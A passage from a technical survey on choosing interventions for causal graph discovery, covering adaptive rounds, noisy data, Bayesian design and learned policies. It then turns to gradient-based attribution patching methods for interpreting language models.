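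The windmill also shows that ν can differ between graphs in the same class. Two graphs that observation can't tell apart may need different numbers of interventions to confirm, so no formula based on the essential graph alone can give the exact number.

### When rounds are limited

Fully adaptive search needs a new round for almost every intervention. If that is too slow, a few rounds give most of the saving.

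*Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery* uses the example of a path of 100 variables whose source is the 42nd. In the first round, the researcher sets every tenth variable, which takes ten interventions. The results show that the source lies between the 40th and 50th variables, so only the stretch between them is still undecided. Setting every second variable in that stretch takes four more interventions, for a total of 14.

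Spacing the first round slightly differently saves one more. The best plans for this path need the following numbers of atomic interventions in the worst case:

| Rounds allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 50 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Adding a second round saves 37 interventions, and all the later rounds together save 7 more. On a long path, two rounds need on the order of √n interventions, because a first round with fewer than √n targets leaves a stretch of at least about √n variables for the second round.

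For general graphs, the paper gives an algorithm that uses on the order of r × n^(1/r) × ν interventions in r rounds, for r up to log n. The algorithm represents each undecided part as a tree whose nodes are its maximal cliques. Every round except the last sets all the variables in about n^(1/r) of these cliques, chosen to split the tree as evenly as possible. The last round sets every variable that still has an undecided edge. No r-round algorithm can guarantee a lower order of growth relative to ν, because on a path the source may always lie in the longest stretch that the previous round left undecided.

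### Unequal costs

The theorem about covered edges extends easily to variables with different intervention costs. The cheapest confirming set is then the vertex cover with the lowest total cost, which is still quick to find on trees. Choo and colleagues also let a researcher trade total cost against the number of interventions by minimizing a weighted sum of the two.

Their guarantee for search assumes equal costs and can fail when costs differ. Suppose the center of a star graph costs 1,000 to set and each of its 100 outer variables costs 1. If an outer variable is the source, the only covered edge runs from it to the center, so confirming the graph costs 1. A researcher who doesn't know which outer variable is the source must either set the center for 1,000 or try the outer variables one at a time, which can cost 100. The ratio of search cost to confirmation cost therefore grows in proportion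 to the number of variables, faster than a logarithmic factor allows.

### Advice that may be wrong

Biologists and engineers often have a good guess about the graph before they run any experiments, but trusting it without testing is risky. Choo, Gouleakis and Bhattacharyya (2023), in *Active causal structure learning with advice*, proved that the verification numbers of any two graphs in the same Markov equivalence class differ by at most a factor of two. Testing an expert's guess therefore takes at most 2ν interventions, where ν is the verification number of the true graph, even if the guess is completely wrong.

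If the test leaves some edges undecided, the method searches outward from the variables it has just set. It runs a version of the clique search on the variables within a certain number of links of them, then on progressively larger neighborhoods. It can stop once a neighborhood contains all the covered edges of the true graph, because orienting those edges determines the direction of all the others.

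The neighborhoods must grow quickly. If the true source of a path is at one end and the expert names the other, widening the neighborhood by one link at a time would take a number of interventions proportional to n. The method instead searches again only when the number of variables with undecided edges is at least the square of what it was at the previous search. The number of interventions in a search depends on the logarithm of the number of these variables, and squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so the final search takes about as many interventions as all the earlier ones combined.

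The total is on the order of ν × log ψ, and never less than the order of ν. Here ψ counts the variables that still have undecided edges after the test, within the smallest neighborhood that contains all the true covered edges. It is zero for a perfect guess and at most n for any guess, so bad advice raises the total by at most a constant factor over the guarantee without advice.

In one simulation, the true graph came from a class of about 1.4 million graphs, and 1,000 random graphs from that class each served as the expert's guess. The search that used the guess beat the search without advice whenever the guess was better than roughly 40% of the class. This suggests that even a mediocre guess can help, although the 40% figure comes from a single true graph.

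### Learning only some of the edges

A researcher who studies melanoma may care only about the links between genes related to the disease. Confirming the directions of those links may need fewer interventions than confirming the whole causal graph, and never needs more. *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) gives a fast algorithm that finds the smallest set of interventions to confirm any chosen edges. However, when the graph is unknown and the directions must be discovered, the logarithmic guarantee for learning the whole graph no longer holds for a chosen subset of edges.

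For example, suppose ten hub variables are all linked to one another, and each has one extra variable attached. The directions of all the edges are unknown, and the researcher wants to learn only those of the ten attachments. If the researcher happens to intervene on the hub that comes first in the causal order, all the other hubs respond. Each of those hubs now has a known parent with no link to its attached variable, so Meek's rules orient its attachment. The experiment directly reveals the direction of the first hub's own attachment, so one intervention orients all ten.

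If the researcher doesn't know the order, each hub they set could turn out to be the last of those still untested. No other untested hub would then respond, and each experiment would orient only one attachment. Finding all ten directions would take ten interventions, although one would have confirmed them.

Choo and Shiragur proved that such gaps are unavoidable in general. In their worst cases, one intervention is enough to confirm the chosen edges, but a search needs about as many interventions as there are variables in the smallest vertex cover of those edges. Intervening on every variable in that cover always works and can be planned in advance, so choosing each experiment from earlier results saves little in these cases.

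Their proof uses an adversary that sees each intervention and then chooses any true graph consistent with the results so far. In practice, the true graph is normally fixed in advance, and then choosing interventions at random helps. A random hub is, on average, in the middle of the causal order, so intervening on it settles about half of the attachments. *Meek Separators and Their Applications in Targeted Causal Discovery* (Shiragur, Zhang and Uhler, 2023) turns this idea into a general algorithm whose expected number of interventions is at most on the order of log n × log ω times the number needed to confirm the chosen edges.

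The algorithm relies on the fact that every undecided part contains one or two variables that, once set, leave only undecided pieces of at most half the size. In a complete graph, the middle variable in the causal order is enough, because setting it shows which variables come before it and which come after. The researcher doesn't know which variable is in the middle, but finding a suitable one or two takes only on the order of log ω random trials.

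In the common special case where a researcher wants to orient all the links within a chosen group of variables, Choo and Shiragur's search also has a logarithmic guarantee without making random choices. It needs at most on the order of log m × ν interventions, where m is the number of variables in the group that still have undecided edges. Because ν is for the whole graph, the guarantee is weak when the group is a small part of a graph that takes many interventions to confirm. In their simulations on the links around one randomly chosen variable, the search used fewer interventions than methods for the full graph, even when those methods stopped as soon as they had oriented the chosen links.

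### Large random graphs and the assumption of unlimited data

Worst-case results may be a poor guide to the graphs researchers encounter in practice. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) describes earlier work by Katz and colleagues, who studied random graphs in which every pair of variables is linked with the same probability. Their bound on the expected number of edges left undecided after the best choice of single-variable interventions approaches a fixed limit as the graph grows.

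The 2025 paper instead chooses intervention targets at random, with equal probability for each variable, and bounds the share of edges given the wrong direction. It assumes that setting a variable detectably shifts every downstream variable and no others, which still allows hidden common causes.

The expected number of wrong edges grows at most in proportion to the number of variables. In a dense random graph, the total number of edges grows with the square of the number of variables, so the share of wrong edges falls toward zero. In a sparse graph, the total grows in proportion to the number of variables, so the theory guarantees only that the average share stays below a constant. In both cases, the share varies less from one graph to the next as the graphs get larger. This variation also shrank in simulations with up to 2,000 variables, except in networks dominated by a few very large hubs.

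These results are encouraging for a biologist who can perturb many genes but has little control over which ones. They don't show how many experiments an adaptive plan would need, because the design doesn't use the results of earlier experiments to choose later ones.

The worst-case theorems on confirmation, search, limited rounds, advice and chosen edges assume unlimited data from every intervention, so every cut edge reveals its direction without error. Adaptive plans depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose the source of the 15-variable path is X12, but a noisy first experiment on X8 suggests that the source is to the left of X8. The researcher next sets X4 and then X6, and both experiments correctly indicate that the source is further right. The search ends at X7, and no result contradicts the first one. The fixed plan would also have set X10, which would have pointed to the right and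 contradicted the result for X8. The fixed plan's four extra interventions, unnecessary with perfect data, help check the others when the data are noisy.

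## Choosing experiments when the data are noisy

In noise-free adaptive search, each intervention is needed only once, because one intervention reveals the direction of every edge it cuts. With real data, each run gives one noisy sample, so the researcher has to repeat an intervention until its result is clear. Weak influences take more repeats than strong ones, so a plan with few interventions may still need many samples.

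### How often to repeat an intervention

*Causal Discovery in Action* (Panayiotou and Şimşek, 2026) calculates how many repeats are needed for chain-reaction machines, in which, for example, a ball topples a domino that presses a button. Each object has at most one trigger. The researcher blocks one object per run and records which of the others move. Objects downstream of the blocked one never move, but small misalignments sometimes stop other objects too, so a single run can make an unaffected object look downstream.

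Suppose that every unaffected object moves with probability at least q in each run. The probability that it stays still in all n runs is at most (1 − q)^n, which is less than e^(−qn). A machine with N objects has N(N − 1) ordered pairs to classify. To classify all of them correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to block each object

(1/q) × [ln(N(N − 1)) + ln(1/δ)]

times, rounded up. For 95% confidence, this gives:

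| Objects | q | Runs per object | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 15 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 75 | 750 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 25 | 2,500 |

Both ten-object machines need the same ten interventions, but the less reliable one needs five times as many samples.

The formula gives every object as many runs as the least reliable pair requires. A researcher who checks the results along the way can stop repeating the easy interventions early and use the remaining runs for the hard ones.

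### Sampling until one graph beats every rival

In the fixed-confidence approach, the researcher chooses an acceptable probability of error, δ, and keeps sampling until the data support one graph over every rival by a large enough margin. Elahi, Wei and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to causal graphs in *Adaptive Online Experimental Design for Causal Discovery*. They assume discrete variables, faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and enough observational data to determine the observational distribution and essential graph exactly.

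Under these assumptions, each candidate graph predicts an exact distribution for every intervention. For example, if A and B share an edge and nothing else affects either of them, A → B implies that setting A to 1 gives B the distribution it has in the observational data when A is 1, whereas B → A implies that setting A to 1 leaves B's overall distribution unchanged.

A sample's evidence for one graph over another is the log of the ratio between the probabilities the two graphs assign to it. The average of this log ratio over samples from the true graph is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero only when both graphs predict the same distribution, and then no number of samples can distinguish them.

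Elahi and colleagues use the KL divergence to prove a lower bound on the average number of samples. It applies to any method that keeps its probability of error below δ whichever graph in the class is true:

average samples ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / c

c = max over α of [ min over rivals D of Σ α_s KL(P_s ‖ P_s^D) ]

Here α_s is the share of samples that the researcher spends on intervention s, P_s is the true distribution under that intervention, and P_s^D is the one that rival D predicts. The best allocation is the one that gathers evidence fastest against the hardest rival. (The published theorem has ln(4/δ) in the numerator, but its proof gives ln(1/(4δ)).)

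Suppose the true graph is A ← B → C and the researcher can set only A or C. As in the earlier example of this path, setting A can rule out A → B → C but not A ← B ← C. Setting C can rule out the second graph but not the first.

Now suppose that A has the weaker link to B, so each sample from setting A gives an average of 0.1 units of evidence against its rival, and each sample from setting C gives 0.3. If the researcher takes a share α of the samples from A, evidence against the two rivals grows by 0.1α and 0.3(1 − α) per sample. The smaller rate is largest when the two are equal, at 0.075 each, so the best plan takes three quarters of the samples from A (α = 3/4), even though A is the less informative setting. For δ = 0.05 the numerator is 1.61, so the researcher needs at least 21.5 samples on average. Dividing samples evenly between A and C would raise that minimum to 32.

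The researcher can't calculate this allocation in advance, because it depends on the true graph. The track-and-stop algorithm of Elahi and colleagues estimates it during the experiment:

1. Choose a graph separating system, so that the available interventions cut every undecided edge, and try each intervention once.
2. Find the graph that best fits the data so far, and the rival that is hardest to distinguish from it under the current allocation.
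3. Shift the allocation toward the interventions that best separate these two graphs.
4. If any intervention has had fewer than √t of the t samples so far, sample the least-used one. Otherwise, sample the intervention that is furthest behind its recommended share.
5. Stop when the total evidence against the closest rival passes a threshold that keeps the probability of error below δ. If it hasn't, return to step 2.

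Without the √t rule in step 4, a few unlucky early samples could make a useful intervention look worthless, and the algorithm might never try it again.

Elahi and colleagues prove that as δ approaches zero, the average number of samples their algorithm uses grows at the same rate as the lower bound. However, this version of the algorithm must compare every graph in the Markov equivalence class, and the number of graphs can grow exponentially with the number of undecided edges. Their practical version learns the cut edges of each intervention separately and gives more samples to the interventions whose edges are hardest to orient. It keeps the limit on errors, but its guarantee on sample size is weaker. It can also return contradictory edge directions, in which case they recommend lowering δ and collecting more data.

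In simulations on complete graphs of five to seven variables, the practical version made fewer errors than four other methods given the same number of samples. Its advantage grew with the number of variables and the density of the graph. It also did better on a simulated protein-signaling network with 17 edges.

Some of track-and-stop's advantage in these comparisons may come from better analysis of the data rather than better choice of experiments. Track-and-stop compared the data with exact predicted distributions, whereas the random baseline drew from the same interventions but oriented edges with independence tests.

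### Starting with no data

*FOCUS* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents an algorithm of the same name that needs no observational data collected in advance. In each round, the algorithm either observes the system passively or sets one variable, and it gets one new sample. It assumes that influences are linear with Gaussian noise, and that the researcher knows limits on the noise and on edge strengths, including the smallest strength a real edge can have.

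FOCUS also has a more demanding goal than track-and-stop. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return the correct graph and estimate the strength of every edge to within ε. The lower bound again depends on the hardest rival, but the rivals now include models with the correct graph but an edge strength that is wrong by at least 2ε. The threshold is 2ε because one estimate cannot be within ε of two values that far apart.

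Xu and Zhang prove that an optimal plan needs only interventions that set a variable to the lowest or highest value in its permitted range. In a linear Gaussian system, setting a variable to u shifts the averages of the other variables in proportion to u and leaves their spread unchanged. The evidence against any rival is therefore a constant plus a multiple of u², so moving samples from the middle of the range to its ends never loses evidence. With six variables, this leaves 13 options: two values for each variable, plus passive observation.

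FOCUS allocates samples much as track-and-stop does. Xu and Zhang prove that the average number of samples FOCUS uses grows in proportion to ln(1/δ), as the lower bound does, although it can exceed that bound by a constant factor that depends on the system.

The tests of FOCUS used systems of five to seven variables, with 1,000 random systems in each of five settings. FOCUS improved slightly more slowly than the other methods at first, then overtook them on both the graph and the edge strengths. One of the other methods used the same estimator but chose interventions at random, so comparing FOCUS with it does show a benefit from better choices. The estimated graph was often correct before the edge strengths had settled, so a researcher who needs the strengths shouldn't stop as soon as the graph is clear.

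The main obstacle to using FOCUS on larger systems is computation. Its exact version goes through every possible causal order, and there are 5,040 orders for seven variables and 3.6 million for ten. Faster approximations exist, but the proofs for the exact version don't automatically apply to them.

### What an interventional sample is worth

FOCUS treats observational and interventional samples as equally expensive. In medicine and genetics, observations are often much cheaper, so it matters how many of them can replace one intervention. Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026) answer this question in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* for two variables, assuming that any influence is linear and the noise is Gaussian. They compare three graphs: an arrow in either direction, or no link.

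In their Bayesian analysis, the researcher gives each graph a prior probability and updates it with the data to get a posterior probability. If the variables are linked and all the data are observational, the posterior probability of the true direction never approaches 1, however large the sample. If a fixed share of the samples is interventional, the probability of a wrong graph falls roughly as e^(−ND), where N is the total number of samples and D depends on the mix of observational and interventional samples.

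Lungu and colleagues report D for one example in which the researcher intervenes on the cause. We can use these values to estimate how many samples it takes to reduce the probability of a wrong graph to 0.1%:

| Share of observational samples | D | Total samples | Interventional samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 13 | 12 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 23 | 12 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 99 | 10 |

These sample sizes are rough because the formula describes long-run behavior. By these estimates, going from 50% to 90% observational data adds about 77 observations and saves only one or two interventions. In this example, observational data are worth adding if collecting them takes almost no money or effort, but they are a poor substitute for interventions.

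If the total number of samples is fixed, replacing interventions on the cause with observations usually slows learning. Doing so can help when the intervention sets the cause to a value that is small compared with its natural variation, and the link is neither very weak nor very strong. The observations then help estimate the strength of the link.

If the researcher intervenes on the effect, a mix of interventions and observations is always best, because they need observations to detect a link and interventions to find its direction.

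When there is no link between the two variables, the probability of choosing the wrong graph falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√N, even with interventional data. A graph with an extremely weak arrow fits the data almost as well as a graph with none, so the weak arrow is hard to rule out. These results cover only two variables, and the relative value of observational and interventional data could be quite different in a larger graph.

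### Expected information gain

Bayesian selection chooses the experiment that should reduce uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty about the graph G is its entropy, H(G) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the current probability of each graph. The expected information gain of an experiment e is

EIG(e) = H(G) − average over outcomes x of H(G | x, e)

The average weights each outcome by its current probability.

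Suppose the essential graph is A – B – C and its three members are equally likely. The initial entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With perfect data, setting B gives a different result for each graph, so the gain is the full 1.58 bits.

Suppose the researcher sets A instead. With probability 1/3, B and C respond, which identifies the graph as A → B → C. With probability 2/3, neither responds, and two equally likely graphs remain, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average remaining entropy is 2/3 of a bit, so the expected gain is 1.585 − 0.667 ≈ 0.92 bits.

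Noise reduces both gains. If the researcher misreads each variable's response 10% of the time, independently, one run yields 0.89 bits for setting B and 0.68 bits for setting A. B is still the better target, but its advantage is smaller because setting A provides redundant readings. Either both other variables respond or neither does, so the researcher can use each reading to check the other. When the researcher sets B, one variable can respond without the other, so the readings are less useful for detecting errors.

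### Approximating the gain

Calculating the expected gain exactly is impractical for larger systems. There are about 4.2 × 10^18 causal graphs on ten variables, and each experiment can have a continuous range of outcomes. One approximation, nested Monte Carlo, draws a graph from the current probabilities, simulates an experiment on it, and uses a second random sample of graphs to estimate how much the result would change those probabilities. It then averages over many simulations. Zhang, Dong and Huan (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning*, found that the estimate is badly biased when the second sample is small.

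Several methods use estimates of this kind or a substitute for them:

- CBED (causal Bayesian experimental design) chooses both the variable to set and its value. One version searches for the best pair with Bayesian optimization, a technique for functions that are expensive to evaluate.
- ABCI (active Bayesian causal inference) estimates the gain about a particular causal question and can use nested Monte Carlo to do so.
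- Gradient-based intervention targeting ranks targets by gradients of the causal model in training instead of estimating the information gain.

As Xu and Zhang point out, finite-data methods like these usually work within a fixed budget. Unlike track-and-stop and FOCUS, they have no rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to stop.

If each experiment produces a single number, a much cheaper score is available. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, scores an experiment by how much the candidate explanations disagree about its result:

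score = Σ p_h (m_h − μ)²

where p_h is the probability of explanation h, m_h is the result it predicts, and μ is the average prediction. If the noise is Gaussian, with the same variance σ² for every explanation and experiment, the information gain is approximately score/(2σ²) when the predictions are close together. (The gain is in natural-logarithm units here.) With 100 explanations and 200 experiments, scoring every experiment took about 10 microseconds, compared with 58 milliseconds for a numerical calculation of the information gain.

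### Learned policies

CBED and ABCI look only one experiment ahead, so they can miss a first experiment that is useful mainly because it makes later experiments more informative. A learned policy can plan for the whole sequence. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network on simulated systems to take the results so far and output the next variable to set and its value. The training rewards the information gained over the whole sequence, so the network can learn to choose an experiment with a small immediate gain if it leads to a larger one later. Most of the computation happens during training, before the first experiment, so the trained network chooses each experiment almost instantly.

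In one test on simulated systems of 30 variables, the policy planned 15 stages of experiments and recovered the graph more accurately than random selection, CBED and two other learned designs did. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network to interpret each method's results, so the comparison mostly reflects the choice of experiments.

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) trains a small language model to choose experiments when the researcher already knows the graph and needs to learn how each variable responds to its causes. At each step, the language model proposes four interventions. ACE tries each one in the environment and trains a copy of the causal model on the result. It then carries out the intervention with the highest score, which depends mostly on how much the copy improved.

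The language model learns from pairs of the best and worst proposals. Cooper and Velasquez use comparisons because the typical improvement fell about 500-fold during training, while the ranking of proposals stayed fairly stable. A conventional reinforcement learning method, which has to predict the size of the improvement, did much worse.

On systems of five variables, ACE had a median error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a method based on expected information gain. On 30 variables, its average error was 1.95, compared with about 5.8 for random selection. However, ACE tries out four candidates at every step before choosing, and random selection does not. In a laboratory, each tryout would be another experiment that costs money.

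### Designing for one question

Many researchers don't need the whole graph. In the example of A – B – C, suppose the only question is whether A influences C. The answer is yes for one of the three graphs, so the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. With perfect data, setting either A or B answers the question. Setting B gives an extra 0.66 bits about edge directions, but these don't affect the answer, so the researcher can choose whichever intervention is cheaper.

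Zhang and colleagues build this idea into their policy, which they call GO-CBED. The researcher specifies a quantity of interest z, such as the effect of one variable on another, and the policy maximizes

average of log [ p(z | all results) / p(z) ]

If z is the graph itself, this is ordinary causal discovery.

The probability of z given all the results is also hard to calculate, so a second network learns to estimate it. Using an estimate in place of the true probability cannot raise the average, so the training objective never exceeds the information gained. However, it may still favor experiments whose results make the probability of z easier for the second network to estimate.

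In an example with six variables, the researcher wants to predict X5 and X6 after setting X3 to 10. To learn the whole model, the researcher would choose to intervene on X1 and X2, but to answer only this question, the researcher would choose X3 and X2. In tests of up to ten stages, a policy trained to learn all the model's parameters learned more about them than GO-CBED did but was much worse at answering the question.

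The results were similar when the graph was unknown. On simulated ten-gene networks based on *E. coli*, for the first three stages GO-CBED performed about as well as random selection and a policy trained to find the graph. After that, it clearly outperformed both.

### When simple selection is enough

Sophisticated methods for choosing experiments help most when the budget is small for the size of the problem, because with a larger budget even a simple method eventually runs the useful experiments.

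Guo tested this on a related problem, choosing experiments to find out why a machine-learning method works. The researcher starts with a list of possible explanations, each of which predicts the result of every available experiment. The main tests used five explanations, ten experiments, and a budget of four. When the predictions were accurate, random selection identified the correct explanation 95.9% of the time, which left little room for improvement. MECHVAR's variance score and expected information gain both reached 100%.

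When predictions were less accurate, the variance score identified the correct explanation 61.0% of the time after one experiment, 94.1% after four and 96.7% after eight. The informed methods' results became more similar as the budget grew. With 12 explanations, 24 experiments and a budget of four, the accuracy of random selection fell to 52.3%, while the variance score still reached 93.6%. Guo treats these comparisons of budget and problem size as exploratory.

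Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, found that targeted selection did not reduce the data needed to learn causal graphs from images. In a controlled task with simulated dominoes, one strategy intervened on each variable in turn, and the other chose the variable with the most undecided edges. Both recovered the true graph with either 1,800 or 3,600 added records. Adding the same number of observations instead left six edges undecided, so interventions were necessary.

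This is limited evidence against targeting. The experiment used three random seeds, and both strategies succeeded even at the smaller budget, so it couldn't show whether one would have done better with fewer records. The targeting rule was also a simple one that counted undecided edges instead of estimating information gain. Ghassami and colleagues had already found that a similar rule did worse than random selection on noise-free data.

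More experiments don't always narrow the gap between methods. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on 30 variables, the advantage of their policy grew over the 15 stages, probably because the budget was still too small for the simpler methods to catch up. An informed rule for choosing experiments doesn't guarantee an advantage. In Cooper and Velasquez's tests, also on 30 variables, choosing the experiment with the most uncertain prediction was no better than choosing at random or in turn.

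Choosing experiments for the wrong goal can be worse than choosing at random. In another of Guo's tests, a classifier of handwritten digits could rely on the image or on hidden shortcuts, and the task was to find out which it used. One method chose the experiment with the highest expected classifier accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect identification at every budget from zero to four, this method scored 0.78, compared with about 0.87 for random selection, 0.90 for the variance score and 0.91 for expected information gain.

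### Wrong models and wrong priors

All of these methods choose experiments by comparing the predictions of candidate models. If the true model isn't among the candidates, more data may not correct the error. Elahi and colleagues tested this by starting track-and-stop with an incorrect essential graph, which can happen when there are too few observations. On 50 random graphs of ten variables, track-and-stop and the other methods stopped improving before they reached the correct graph. Track-and-stop settled faster than the others, but a researcher couldn't rely on its stated confidence, because the guarantee assumes the essential graph is correct.

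FOCUS avoids this problem because it doesn't start from an essential graph, but its guarantee depends on linear influences, Gaussian noise and known limits on edge strengths. If a real edge is weaker than the assumed minimum, for example, the true model isn't one of the candidates.

A wrong prior is less serious if it still gives the true graph some probability and the experiments can distinguish that graph from the alternatives. In the two-variable analysis by Lungu and colleagues, the prior permanently affects the relative probability of the two causal directions if all the data are observational. In one of their simulations, the wrong direction remained more probable even as the sample grew. With interventional data, the true direction eventually becomes more probable, and the exponent D doesn't depend on the prior.

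With a small budget, though, the prior still affects which experiments the researcher runs. Learned policies also train on systems drawn from the prior, so they may choose poor experiments for a system unlike any of those. Zhang and colleagues report that GO-CBED's performance declines only gradually when the assumed noise or prior is wrong, but they list a large mismatch as a limitation.

Guo measured the effect of wrong predictions and wrong noise levels, using five explanations and a budget of four experiments. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each method identified the correct explanation. The prediction errors are in the same units as the results, and the methods assumed that the results had a noise level of 0.22.

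| Condition | Random | Test the favorite | Information gain | Variance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictions and noise level | 95.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Typical prediction error of 0.5 | 75.3 | 91.1 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| Typical prediction error of 1.0 | 50.3 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Noise three times the assumed level | 73.8 | 92.1 | 94.2 | 94.7 |

"Test the favorite" chooses the experiment that best separates the leading explanation from the average of the others. With prediction errors of 0.5 or triple the assumed noise, it did about 3 percentage points worse than the variance score, probably because it used some of its four experiments to test a wrong favorite. The variance score and information gain differed too little to show that either was better.

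Informed selection was better than random selection even when its predictions were poor. But with prediction errors of 1.0, the best method was wrong about a third of the time, so improving the predictions would have helped more than switching between informed methods.

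## Estimating patching effects with gradients

Attribution patching predicts the effect of every patch from the network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an activation moves slightly. The estimates take very little compute, but some are badly wrong. Researchers have since developed several corrections that keep most of the compute savings.

### From a patch to a slope

If the researcher changes only component n and lets the rest of the model compute as usual, the metric L depends only on the value of n. An exact patch moves that value from n(x) to n(x′) and measures L there. Attribution patching takes the slope of L at n(x) and assumes that it stays the same all the way to n(x′). This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

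L( M(x | do(n ← n(x′))) ) ≈ L( M(x) ) + (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

Subtracting L(M(x)) from both sides leaves the patching effect on the left and its estimate on the right:

estimate(n; x, x′) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

The gradient ∂L/∂n comes from the unpatched run on x. An activation is usually a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

In the earlier example with the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower, patching one head raised the metric from −4 to −1, an effect of 3. Suppose the head outputs only two numbers, (1, 0.5) on the Colosseum prompt and (3, 0) on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the gradient is (1.2, −0.8). The estimate is 2 × 1.2 + (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 2.8. The attribution error, which is the exact effect minus the estimate, is 0.2.

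One forward pass on each prompt gives the activation differences for all components. One backward pass from the metric then gives the gradient for every activation, because it calculates each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it. Estimating each component's patching effect then takes only a few multiplications.

Attribution patching therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many components there are. For 144 attention heads and 100 prompt pairs, that is 300 passes, compared with 14,600 for exact patching. Kramár and colleagues counted 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla. At 100 forward passes per second, exact patching of all of them would take about ten months for a single prompt pair.

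The choice of metric matters more for attribution patching than for exact patching. Some researchers measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence between the model's patched and unpatched output distributions. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that attribution patching can't use this metric. KL divergence is never negative and is zero for the unpatched run, so its gradient there is zero and every component gets a score of zero. A logit difference avoids this problem.

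### Saturated attention

A straight line is a poor approximation when L hardly responds to a small change in a component but responds strongly to a large one. Suppose that an attention head gives one token the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z measures how far that token's score exceeds the scores of the other tokens, and that L = 10w. On the original prompt z is 6, so w is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. On the contrasting prompt z is −2 and w is 0.119.

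The exact effect of patching z is 10 × (0.119 − 0.998), or about −8.8. The slope at z = 6 is only 0.025, so the gradient estimate is −8 × 0.025 = −0.2, which makes the component look almost irrelevant even though patching it removes most of L.

If the researcher swaps the two prompts, the gradient comes from z = −2, where the slope is 1.05. The estimate is 8.4, close to the exact effect of 8.8. The same two prompts can therefore give a good estimate or a useless one, depending on which supplies the gradient.

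Kramár and colleagues found that this problem, called saturation, was a major reason attribution patching missed important components. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position so far. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. When one token already has nearly all the weight, a slight change in a query or key barely changes the weights, but a full patch can shift weight to another token. In the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B, many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights substantially.

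Their repair calculates the softmax step exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

estimate = (patched weights − original weights) · ∂L/∂(attention weights)

In the example, this gives −0.88 × 10 = −8.8, which is correct because L is linear in w. The later layers of a real model are not linear, so the estimate has some error.

For queries, the repair combines the queries from the contrasting prompt with the keys from the original one and computes the new attention weights directly. Keys require more computation, because changing one key affects the attention of every later position. With T tokens, recalculating all the weights for each key takes on the order of T³ operations. But changing one key leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportions to one another, and Kramár and colleagues use this to reduce the number of operations to the order of T². Repairing all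 queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

### Effects that cancel

The second cause of missed components is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true total.

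Self-repair can produce this pattern, because later components push the output back toward its original value.

Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect raises the estimate from 0.05 to 5. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates, leaving the component's own layer out of the count because blocking it always gives zero. In a model with 24 layers, the average is (5 + 22 × 0.05) / 23, or about 0.27. That is still below the true effect of 0.5, but it is about five times the original estimate, so the component moves up the ranking.

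For a model with L layers, GradDrop takes L extra backward passes, or (L + 1)/2 if the researcher reuses intermediate results. Unlike the attention repair, it requires more additional computation as the model gets deeper.

Kramár and colleagues checked whether the neurons that GradDrop recovered had been missed because of cancellation. For two of the three neurons with the largest corrections, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect (the median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect), so other routes must have canceled most of it. The third had no direct effect, but two indirect routes may have canceled each other, which GradDrop can also detect.

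AtP*, the full method, combines both repairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single prompt pairs. For averages over many prompts, they recommend the attention repair alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons, because cancellation tends to vary between prompt pairs. They take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that positive effects on some prompts don't offset negative effects on others.

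In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less total compute than any alternative tested. It missed a small minority of components. It worked only somewhat less well on a pair of unrelated text passages than on carefully matched prompts. The study evaluated how well the method ranked components and didn't measure how close the estimated effects were to the exact ones. The study also provides a way to check whether large effects remain undetected.

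Kramár and colleagues are less confident in gradient estimates for larger components. Replacing a whole layer's output is a bigger change than replacing one neuron's, so a linear approximation is more likely to be inaccurate. There are also far fewer layers than neurons, so it is often practical to patch each layer and measure the effect directly.

### Scoring connections

A researcher may want to know which components matter and also which connections between them matter. Patching the edge from u to v changes what v receives from u, while every other component still receives u's original output.

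Models have more edges than components, so exact patching of edges takes even more computation. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Testing each pair of heads once takes 9,504 forward passes per prompt pair, plus the two unpatched runs.

Syed and colleagues extended attribution patching to edges in a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). The input to v is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so changing u's share by some amount changes v's whole input by the same amount. The score of an edge is therefore

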